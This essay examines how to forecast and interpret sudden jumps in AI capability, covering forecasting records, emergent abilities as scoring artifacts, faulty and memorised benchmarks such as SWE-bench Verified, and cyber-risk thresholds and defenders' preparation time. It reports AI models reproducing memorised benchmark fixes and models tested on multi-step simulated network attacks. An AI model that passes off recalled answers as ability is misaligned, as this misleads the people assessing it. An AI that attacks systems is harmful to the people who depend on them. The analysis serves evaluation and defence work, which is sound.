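Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which explains some of the miss but probably not much. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which worked under no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had not done better, and was surprised when the contest opened that forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH even by 2025.

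Minerva's result came out on the day the forecasts were to be judged. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic.

Five years later, most forecasters were still underestimating AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. They reached 94% by September.

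Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey in which they boldly predicted that during 2025 AI would close most of the gap to the best human score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. By the time of the review, a model had passed the median human expert.

### Were the results above the trend?

People who trust trends have a good answer to much of this record. A forecaster who guesses too low may simply have failed to extend the trend line, and that mistake is evidence for extrapolation. FrontierMath is the clearest example. Around the end of 2025, another forecaster extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from 154, the best score at the time, at 15.5 points a year. That gave 169 for the end of 2026, which corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers. The forecaster lowered this to perhaps 80%, expecting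 progress to slow near the top of the test. The actual result exceeded the trend and came three months early. But Todd's forecast was 62 percentage points too low, and 53 of those points were the gap between it and the extrapolation. The comparison may be a little unfair to Todd, who could have made the forecast before some of the trend data existed.

The jump on MATH is harder to explain away. The benchmark was new, and at the time of the contest researchers had published results for only a couple of models, so forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate. A commenter on the 2022 results suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On one of them, LAMBADA, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. A forecaster who knew that would have given a much wider range for MATH, though probably not a central estimate of 50%. The MATH record also kept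 rising after Minerva, rather than staying flat until slower progress caught up, and reached 69.6% by June 2023.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also made the forecast that Christiano had asked for, on whether an AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or more, while Christiano started at 4% and moved to 8% after looking through past papers. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold standard in 2025. Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability that Christiano settled on, so the result favours his view by about two to one, or four to one against Christiano's first estimate. This is modest evidence from a single question, and both men had thought the outcome less likely than not. It is also weak evidence about trend lines, because Christiano had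 warned that theorem-proving was too young a field to have a trend he could extend that far.

| Case | Forecast beforehand | Result | Compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on Penn Treebank, 2020 | – | – | One or two years ahead |
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above the last record, but with almost no trend to extend |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Unclear |
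| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | 8% and at least 16% | Yes | No usable trend |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Somewhat above a line that gave about 85% |

Only GPT-3 was well ahead of an established trend, and its critics thought the size of that lead was unimportant. The table is therefore better evidence that people underestimate AI than that AI capabilities jump. It also shows that extrapolation is limited, because a new test may have no trend to extrapolate until after the surprising result. New tests often measure what AI has just become able to do.

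### How different methods handle a jump

Extrapolation gives no warning of a jump. Its prediction interval is based on how far past results strayed from the trend line, so it allows for jumps only if the earlier data contained some. Its great advantage is that it isn't affected by people's reluctance to believe in fast progress, which is why it beat Todd's forecast on FrontierMath.

Experts can use information that isn't in any graph. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters at first put their 95th percentile for the 2024 score on the MATH benchmark at only 55%, because they hadn't taken account of Minerva, which had already passed 50%. AI experts gave much higher forecasts, and may have heard about Minerva in time. But experts are poor at judging how far ahead they can predict. Yudkowsky recalls asking a gathering of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that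 AI definitely could not do within two years. They were silent until one of them named a set of reasoning puzzles called Winograd schemas. That answer was only narrowly correct, because AI solved them the year after the two-year period ended.

Expert opinion can also jump. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year, to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. The wording of the question can change such estimates by 10 to 15 years, so a shift of that size is hard to interpret.

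A third method is to forecast the causes of progress separately and add up their effects. Steinhardt did this for MATH in July 2022. He listed the likely sources of improvement over the coming year, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning methods, and estimated how many percentage points each could add. The actual score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data, and had not considered that the next record-holder might have less specialised training than Minerva, which it did, so some of his errors cancelled out.

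This method can give warning of a jump when its cause is already visible. Hypermind's median forecast for the June 2023 MMLU score was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out that combining two published techniques should give 74.2%, so the forecast was probably too low even without new inventions. The actual score was far outside the forecasters' range. Someone who knows that a company is about to train a model 100 times larger can likewise expect a big step, even without knowing which abilities it will bring. The method fails when the important cause is missing from the list, as new training techniques usually are.

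Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking many indicators in real time, using systems designed to detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. They also say the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated its methods are. In the cases above, extending the trend line and then adjusting for visible causes would have produced better forecasts than unaided judgement, but this method does not account for a jump whose cause nobody has thought of.

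### Putting a jump into the forecast

A forecaster can allow for such a jump without claiming to know what will cause it. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the scatter follows the usual bell curve. A rise of more than 21 points is two standard deviations above the average and has a chance of about 2%. Now add a 20% chance that something unexpected brings an extra 8 points. The average forecast becomes

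15 + 0.2 × 8 = 16.6

which is a small change. In years with a jump, however, the bell curve is centred on 23, and the chance of exceeding 21 is about 75%. Putting the two kinds of year together gives

0.8 × 2.3% + 0.2 × 75% = 17%

| Chance of a jump | Average rise | Chance of more than 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 2% |
| 5% | 15.4 | 6% |
| 10% | 15.8 | 10% |
| 20% | 16.6 | 17% |

Two forecasters can therefore almost agree about the average and still differ sevenfold on the probability of the outcome a defender fears most. Someone planning an ordinary budget can ignore the jump term, but a defender whose network becomes unsafe at 21 points needs to account for it, even if they think a jump is unlikely.

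Widening the bell curve to allow for jumps would also make slower years more likely, although the argument for jumps gives no reason to expect them. A single curve with the same average and overall spread as the 20% forecast has a standard deviation of 4.4 and gives nearly the same chance of a rise above 21 points, but it more than doubles the chance of a rise below 9 points, from 1.8% to about 4%.

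The weak point is the 20%, which is a guess that new evidence would correct only slowly. The chance of five years without a jump is 33% if the true chance of a jump is 20% a year, and 77% if it is 5%. Five years without a jump would favour the lower figure by little more than two to one, about as strongly as the Olympiad result favoured Yudkowsky.

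## The case that many jumps are products of measurement

A surprising score depends on the test as well as the model. If a test gives no credit for partial success, contains broken questions, or has leaked into a model's training data, the score can jump while the model improves at its usual pace. The same faults can hide a real jump. People who attribute many jumps to measurement usually accept that AI is improving quickly, but before they change a forecast, they want to know whether the jump also appears under other measures.

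### All-or-nothing scores

The best-known version of the argument is about emergent abilities, which seem to appear only when models pass a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of them come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model has to add two numbers, and the answer has five digits. Under exact-match scoring, it earns a point only if every digit is right. If *p* is the chance of getting any one digit right, and the digits are independent, then

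chance of a fully correct answer = p⁵

average number of wrong digits = 5 × (1 − p)

As *p* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The same answers seem to show a sudden jump in ability only when each is scored as entirely right or wrong.

The researchers tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact match, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many changes each one needed to be correct, the improvement was smooth. They also gave the models many more questions. A model with a true accuracy of 1% will score zero on a 50-question test about 60% of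 the time, so a small model can seem to lack an ability that it has to a slight degree. On the larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance.

They couldn't query most other companies' models, so they used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a rule that gave a point only if the model's favourite option was the correct one. That figure is weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those rules anyway. Google's LaMDA models allowed a more direct check, because their outputs were public. The leaps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

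Finally, they produced jumps on purpose. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs each network rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reaches a milder conclusion than its title suggests. It argues that some of the claimed emergent abilities are mirages, but expressly allows that language models may have real ones.

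### The 20-step attack again

The 20-step attack from earlier works in the same way as the five-digit sum. If a model succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*, it completes the attack with probability p²⁰. On average it gets through p + p² + … + p²⁰ steps before it fails or finishes.

| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing the attack | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
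|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 1% | 11% |
| 90% | 7.9 | 12% | 73% |
| 95% | 12.2 | 36% | 99% |
| 99% | 18.0 | 82% | Almost 100% |

On a 20-step task where one failed step ends the attempt, a model that is 90% reliable at each step gets about twice as far on average as one that is 80% reliable, but it finishes about ten times as often. Testers who run ten attempts and report only whether any succeeded will probably see at least one success from the stronger model and none from the weaker. With 100 attempts, they would have a 69% chance of seeing the weaker model succeed at least once. The recorded date of AI's first success at a task therefore depends partly on how many attempts testers run.

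In AISI's tests, for example, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of one simulated network attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt. The advance therefore looks much smaller when measured by completed steps than by completed attacks.

Partial credit can also mislead, because a model stuck on one very hard step can improve at all the others without getting closer to a successful attack.

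### When the harsh score is the right one

Wei replies that people often care about exactly what an all-or-nothing score measures. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Hacking is often like this. An exploit that corrupts the right memory but crashes before running the attacker's code does not let the attacker in. If a model's chance of completing an attack rises from 1% to 36%, defenders are in much more danger, even if its reliability on each step rose gradually from 80% to 95%.

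This is a good reason to consider such a jump real, but it doesn't show that the jump was unpredictable. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump rises steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach can predict success by measuring height, but not by recording only clearances. However, the paper expresses doubt that forecasters can always find a measure like height, because people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler parts until somebody has done it.

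There is now some evidence that a smooth measure can predict the harsh one, which was an open question when Wei wrote. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted each next word of solutions written by experts. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps of a written solution. The paper used these measurements during training to forecast later test scores across an 18-fold increase in computing, with about half the error of other methods. The measurements were also much better than general text prediction at ranking 18 different models on hard reasoning tests, with a correlation of 0.81 instead of 0.36.

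A developer could use this method to predict some jumps. Outsiders would have more trouble, because they need the model's probabilities for each word, which companies often keep private. The method also requires an expert solution, which may not exist yet for a new kind of attack.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

If scoring rules caused every jump, a continuous measure should remove them all. Several later experiments found that it doesn't.

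Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of text. They compared test scores with each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On MMLU and three other tests of exam knowledge and mathematics, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exam tests, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily mean a model is better at the task. A model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers if it stops being confidently wrong and spreads its probability evenly across the options.

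These results show a bend in the curve more than a jump, since scores rose gradually once models had passed the threshold. But a forecaster with data only from weaker models would have extended a flat line and missed the rise.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found another reason for jumps. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. For each network size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random starting conditions. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The two groups still appeared when error was measured on a continuous scale. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

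They saw something similar when they partly reset and retrained a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, some versions learned to answer multiple-choice questions and others scored near zero. A model three times the size learned the multiple-choice format every time.

This means a jump can be real and still depend a lot on luck. Companies can't afford to train a frontier model 80 times, so they see one draw from the distribution and may mistake a lucky draw for a new rate of progress. Whether frontier models vary this much is uncertain, because the experiments used small networks and partial retraining.

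Scores on a single task often do not rise smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. The other 28 included tasks on which scores jumped suddenly, were noisy, showed no trend, or got worse as models improved at predicting text. Small experimental details can change the trend. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which set up the questions differently.

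A smooth measure can also hide jumps. A model's total loss usually falls smoothly during training, but *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) split that loss among groups of similar examples and found breakthroughs that the total had concealed. Averaging many benchmarks into one index can likewise hide jumps on individual benchmarks.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers still don't know which of the others reflect a real change in a model's internal workings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that before claiming an ability has emerged, researchers try a continuous score, compare tasks of similar difficulty, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, and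 look inside the model for changes that came before the visible jump. These checks are sensible, but few outsiders could have run them on Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, because only selected partners and testers had access.

### No good y-axis

A more radical argument from 2026 is that general AI capability has no good y-axis, because equal steps on a scale need not be equal gains in ability. The ECI's spacing depends on modelling assumptions, mainly that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Other curves can fit the data about as well and would space the models differently.

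Even with time horizons, which seem more concrete, the size of a jump depends on the scale used, and the data don't determine which scale is right. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. That gain was larger in minutes than all earlier AI progress combined, but it amounted to 1.3 doublings, while getting from one minute to 293 had taken more than eight.

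The choice of scale affects whether a model counts as a jump. Suppose the best time horizon in three successive years is one hour, two hours and four hours, and the next year's model reaches eight. On a logarithmic scale, the new model is exactly on trend. Someone who plots plain hours and extends the latest rise of two hours a year will expect six and conclude that the model is a year ahead of trend.

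The scale can also change as researchers add new tests. Benchmark designers want tests that separate the latest models, and benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many of them test the step-by-step reasoning that the new models were built for. METR's tasks also come from several collections, and its measured progress sped up at about the point where models moved from a collection of short tasks to one of longer tasks. The 2024 acceleration in both measures could therefore be partly a result of changes in the tests. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, but the two measures may not independently confirm that progress sped up.

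The argument is strongest against claims about the shape of long curves, such as whether AI progress is "really" linear or exponential, and weaker against a single jump. A critic can always change the scale so that one company's jump disappears, but the new scale has to apply to every company. If rivals spent a year covering the same range in small steps, compressing that range would make their year of progress look like a standstill.

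Some facts about AI progress stay the same however a test's scale is drawn, so establishing them doesn't require defining a unit of intelligence. If one model outscores another, it still does so when the points are spaced differently. Changing the scale also doesn't affect the date on which a model first completes a fixed task, or how much later a rival matches it. These comparisons still require a sound test and equal conditions, including the same number of attempts.

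### Everyday faults

Most false jumps probably have duller causes than the choice of scale. The same fault can usually work in either direction.

| Fault | How it can create a jump | How it can hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Near the maximum, a few extra correct answers imply a large gain in ability | All strong models get almost the same score |
| Faulty questions | A model guesses what a broken question wants | Scores stop rising although models keep improving |
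| Memorised answers | A model recalls solutions from its training data | Older models had already memorised many answers, so a better one gains little |
| Token budgets | Testers let the new model work for longer than the old ones | Testers stop the new model before it finishes |
| Dates | Analysts date the new model by its announcement and older ones by their release | A company holds back a finished model for months |

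Faulty questions are common even in respected tests. In Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions reportedly have answers that conflict with the scientific literature.

Comparing models at equal token counts can be unfair because token prices differ. GPT-5.5 costs about four to five times less per token than Mythos Preview, so it looks better when testers compare the two at equal cost. Budgets also change over time. On AISI's 32-step attack, most of the older models had fewer attempts or fewer tokens, and *How good is Mythos?* could not draw a trend line for the best attempts.

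A model's lead depends partly on which of several reasonable dates a forecaster gives it. OpenAI presented outstanding results from o3 months before the public could use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview records that staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Using the February date instead of the announcement date would add about 1.4 months to the model's lead, while using the date of general release would shrink it. Either choice is defensible if the forecaster dates every other model in the same way, but outsiders rarely know when a company began using its own models.

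### A plateau and a leap on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI programming, had several of these faults. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in public software projects. A model is given the report and the code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those they thought unfair.

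For nearly a year, the best scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified hardly moved, even though AI was becoming much more useful to working programmers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description hadn't asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

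So 82 of the 500 problems were extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly, which puts the highest fair score at about 83.6%. It may be lower, because the audit covered only part of the test. About six weeks later, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. It failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed more than 50 of the 82, even if all its failures were among them.

*How good is Mythos?* puts this score ten months ahead of trend, the largest lead it found on any benchmark. Much of that lead is due to the plateau, because when a trend line is almost flat, a modest gain in points corresponds to many months of progress.

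Memorisation is the likely explanation. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model referred to a later version of the software, which included a feature that the problem description had not mentioned. The company also tested models from Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks.

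Anthropic's defence was that "memorization is not a primary explanation for Claude Mythos Preview's improvement" on this family of tests. It had used an AI judge to estimate the probability that the model had memorised each solution, but admitted that the method was imperfect. A critic, K. Matthew Dupree, wrote a program to show that if such a judge is sometimes wrong, the method can make improvement look genuine when memorisation explains all of it. The judge's median estimate was also higher for SWE-bench Pro (42%) than for SWE-bench Verified (35%), even though Pro is newer and its designers chose its problems to make memorisation less likely. Either the newer test had leaked more than people thought, or the estimates were unreliable.

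*How good is Mythos?* argues that Anthropic's defence is probably incompatible with the test's known faults. That goes a little too far, because the defence is about the improvement, and earlier models had memorised answers too. The rise from February's record of 80.9% to 93.9% is a gain of 65 problems. If the earlier record-holder had solved none of the 82 faulty problems, only about 14 sound ones were left to solve, so at least 51 of the 65 gains came from faulty ones. But if it had solved 31 of the faulty problems, as GPT-5.2 may have done, up to 45 of the gains could have come from sound ones. Memory or lucky guessing almost certainly explains part of the score, but it may not explain most of the gain.

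OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and on that benchmark Mythos Preview was only about three months ahead of trend. But according to the news site NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

The choice between the two tests also affects estimates of general ability. Epoch AI's index includes SWE-bench Verified but not SWE-bench Pro. Using that set of tests, *How good is Mythos?* estimated that Mythos Preview would score 160.35, about one month ahead of trend, with an uncertainty range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing Verified with Pro and adding a few other tests raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead, with a range from 0.3 to 4.5 months ahead that mostly overlaps the first.

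## The case for judging a jump by the time left to prepare

A hospital's security team needs to know what Mythos Preview could do to the hospital's computers, how soon criminals will have a model as good, and how long repairs will take. Knowing whether the model was one month ahead of trend or seven helps the team little. Some researchers think governments and companies should judge every new model by those three questions, and that a model's distance from a trend line matters only if it changes one of the answers.

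A dangerous ability can arrive on trend. Suppose that a model at 172 on the invented index could break into hospital software without human help. If the index stands at 160 on 1 January and rises steadily by 1.25 points a month, it reaches 172 after 9.6 months. A jump from 130 to 140 some years earlier would have delivered eight months of progress in a day without making any hospital less safe.

### A threshold that ignores the trend

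OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, includes capability thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the highest threshold for hacking, named "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find zero-days of every severity level and develop working exploits for them in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, with no human involved. A model also reaches it if it can invent a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". The definition doesn't include a date, a benchmark score or a comparison with earlier models.

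In December 2025 OpenAI described "High", the level below "Critical", as covering models that can either develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Roughly, a High model makes a human attacker more dangerous, while a Critical one can attack many hardened systems without a human.

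OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before the company releases it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The earlier safeguards make sense because a model that can attack without human help could do damage from inside the laboratory.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to when a model will reach such a level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Like GPT-3's scores, neither percentage measures whether a model can break into a well-defended company, so someone still has to test that ability directly.

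### The adaptation buffer

Dangerous abilities do not stay with the company that first achieves them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Helen Toner explains that although training the very best model keeps getting more expensive, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She writes that an ability that requires a world-class computing cluster often requires only a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

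Toner therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. A government can track the few computing clusters large enough to train the best models. It can't contain a fixed capability for long, because more and more people can afford it. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

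She concludes that society should make good use of the delay, since it can't make the delay permanent. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and still have time to strengthen their defences. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, for example, or build the newest models' skills into common security software before attackers get them.

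Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar proposal a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling which systems people build and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and also blocks useful applications. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of availability. Some measures avoid harmful uses, some defend against them, and some repair the damage afterwards. For a hospital, the last kind might include paper records good enough to treat patients while the computers are down.

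In Toner's view, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting the capability sooner, so that defenders start earlier. She admits that the buffer may still be too short, or the defenders' work too difficult. There may also be no buffer if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking.

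### How long the buffer is now

Most estimates of the buffer compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, points out that publishing the weights gives up those options permanently.

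AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, open-weight models had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months. A full run on the simulated network also cost less with GLM-5.2, at an estimated $46 compared with about $85 for either Opus model.

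Estimates for general ability are mostly shorter. Epoch AI estimated in May that the lag on its general index had averaged four months since January, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated about 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

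Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap in hacking ability using Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI and a newer model, GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, but gave no figure in months.

| Estimate (2026) | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months on average |
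| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | About 2 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |

AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat Mythos Preview's leap. By December, they had largely done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, followed nearly five months later, about seven months after Mythos Preview. On this evidence, the jump reached open-weight models about as fast as ordinary progress had.

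All these lags start from a closed model's announcement or release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Attackers also would not have to wait for an open copy if someone stole a closed model's weights or got around its safeguards.

If the lag is about five months, any defence that takes longer than that has to begin before anyone has publicly demonstrated the capability. People who judge jumps by the time left to prepare therefore still need forecasts, and usually trend lines too.

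### Calculating the slack

Slack is the time defenders have to spare if they start work today:

slack = time to the threshold + time to spread − preparation time

In the invented example, the frontier will reach 172 in 9.6 months. Suppose the capability then takes eight months to become widely available, and the hospitals need 15 months to prepare. The hospitals have 9.6 + 8 − 15 = 2.6 months of slack.

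Now a company releases a model seven months ahead of trend, at 168.75. If progress continues at the old rate from there, the remaining 3.25 points take 2.6 months. The slack becomes 2.6 + 8 − 15 = −4.4 months, so criminals will have the capability 4.4 months before the hospitals are ready. If the threshold had been 27 months away instead of 9.6, the slack would have been 20 months, and the same jump would have left 13, so the hospitals could have kept to their original schedule.

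The result also depends on what later models do.

| Path of later models | Months to the threshold | Slack in months |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Return to the old line | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Level shift | 2.6 | −4.4 |
| Slope change, to 20 points a year | 2.0 | −5.0 |

The hospitals need to know whether the jump will last, but whether it is a level shift or a slope change alters their slack by less than three weeks. If the new model had itself reached 172, it would already have crossed the threshold, and the slack would be 8 − 15 = −7 months regardless of how later models performed.

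This calculation assumes that the capability will still spread in eight months, and the result could reverse if that is wrong. If open-weight developers learn nothing from the leader's jump and continue along their own steady path, they will still reach 172 in 17.6 months. The jump then brings the threshold seven months closer but makes the spread take seven months longer, so the slack stays at 2.6 months. Such a jump can even help, because defenders see the danger sooner and may be able to use the new model themselves. But followers can speed up by copying methods that worked or by training on the leader's outputs, and the Kimi result suggests that they did keep up in 2026.

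Uncertainty about the size of a jump also matters much more when slack is short. Epoch AI's range for Mythos Preview is a lead of three to 13 months. In the tight example with a level shift, a three-month lead leaves a shortfall of 0.4 months, while a 13-month lead passes the threshold outright and leaves a shortfall of seven months. A lead of 0.75 months, the figure in *How good is Mythos?*, would leave almost two months to spare. With 20 months of slack, even a 13-month lead leaves seven months to spare, so the hospitals don't need to settle which estimate is right.

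### When a jump matters more, and when less

A jump matters more than the trend suggests when defenders were going to be ready only just in time. This is common where repairs are slow, because long preparation leaves little time to spare. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, defenders would have to patch vulnerabilities much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

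Publishing a security fix can also create a new danger. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This worked for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster therefore helps less if users still wait for the update.

Shared weaknesses make a shortfall more dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a break-in during those 4.4 months. If they all use different software, about ten will probably be broken into, and neighbouring hospitals can take their patients. If they all depend on one program, and attackers have a 1% chance of finding a way into it, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of no break-ins and a 1% chance that all 1,000 hospitals lose their computers at once.

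Being late also matters more when the harm is irreversible. If a bank can refund stolen money, a defence that arrives four months late allows roughly four months of extra theft. But a late defence can't bring back a patient who died during an attack, or recall a dangerous model whose weights are already public.

A jump matters less where software updates itself overnight, where the next dangerous threshold is far away, or where attackers still lack something the model can't supply. It also matters less if defenders get the model well before anyone else and have the staff to act on what it finds. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window" of this kind. OpenAI sells models to defenders, so it has an interest in describing the present this way, but the lag estimates above at least support the claim that the window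 is short.

### Acting before anyone is sure

Defenders who wait for proof that a jump is real may use up their slack while waiting. Decision theory offers a simple rule for acting under doubt. Act when

probability that the jump is real × loss avoided by acting > cost of acting

A cheaper measure needs less proof because less money is at stake if the alarm is false. Suppose that either of two measures would save a group of hospitals $40 million if a jump is real, and nothing if it isn't. Checking for exposed computers costs $2 million and is worth doing if the probability that the jump is real is above 5%, while a $24 million security programme needs a probability above 60%.

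Being able to stop has a similar effect. Suppose the $24 million pays for a year of extra staff at $2 million a month, and that two months will show whether the jump is real. Hospitals that can cancel then are risking only $4 million. If the jump is real, they spend the other $20 million and avoid $40 million of losses, which is a gain of $20 million on the rest of the programme. They should start when

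probability × $20 million > $4 million

or at any probability above 20%. The programme is the same, but the right to cancel cuts the proof it needs from 60% to 20%.

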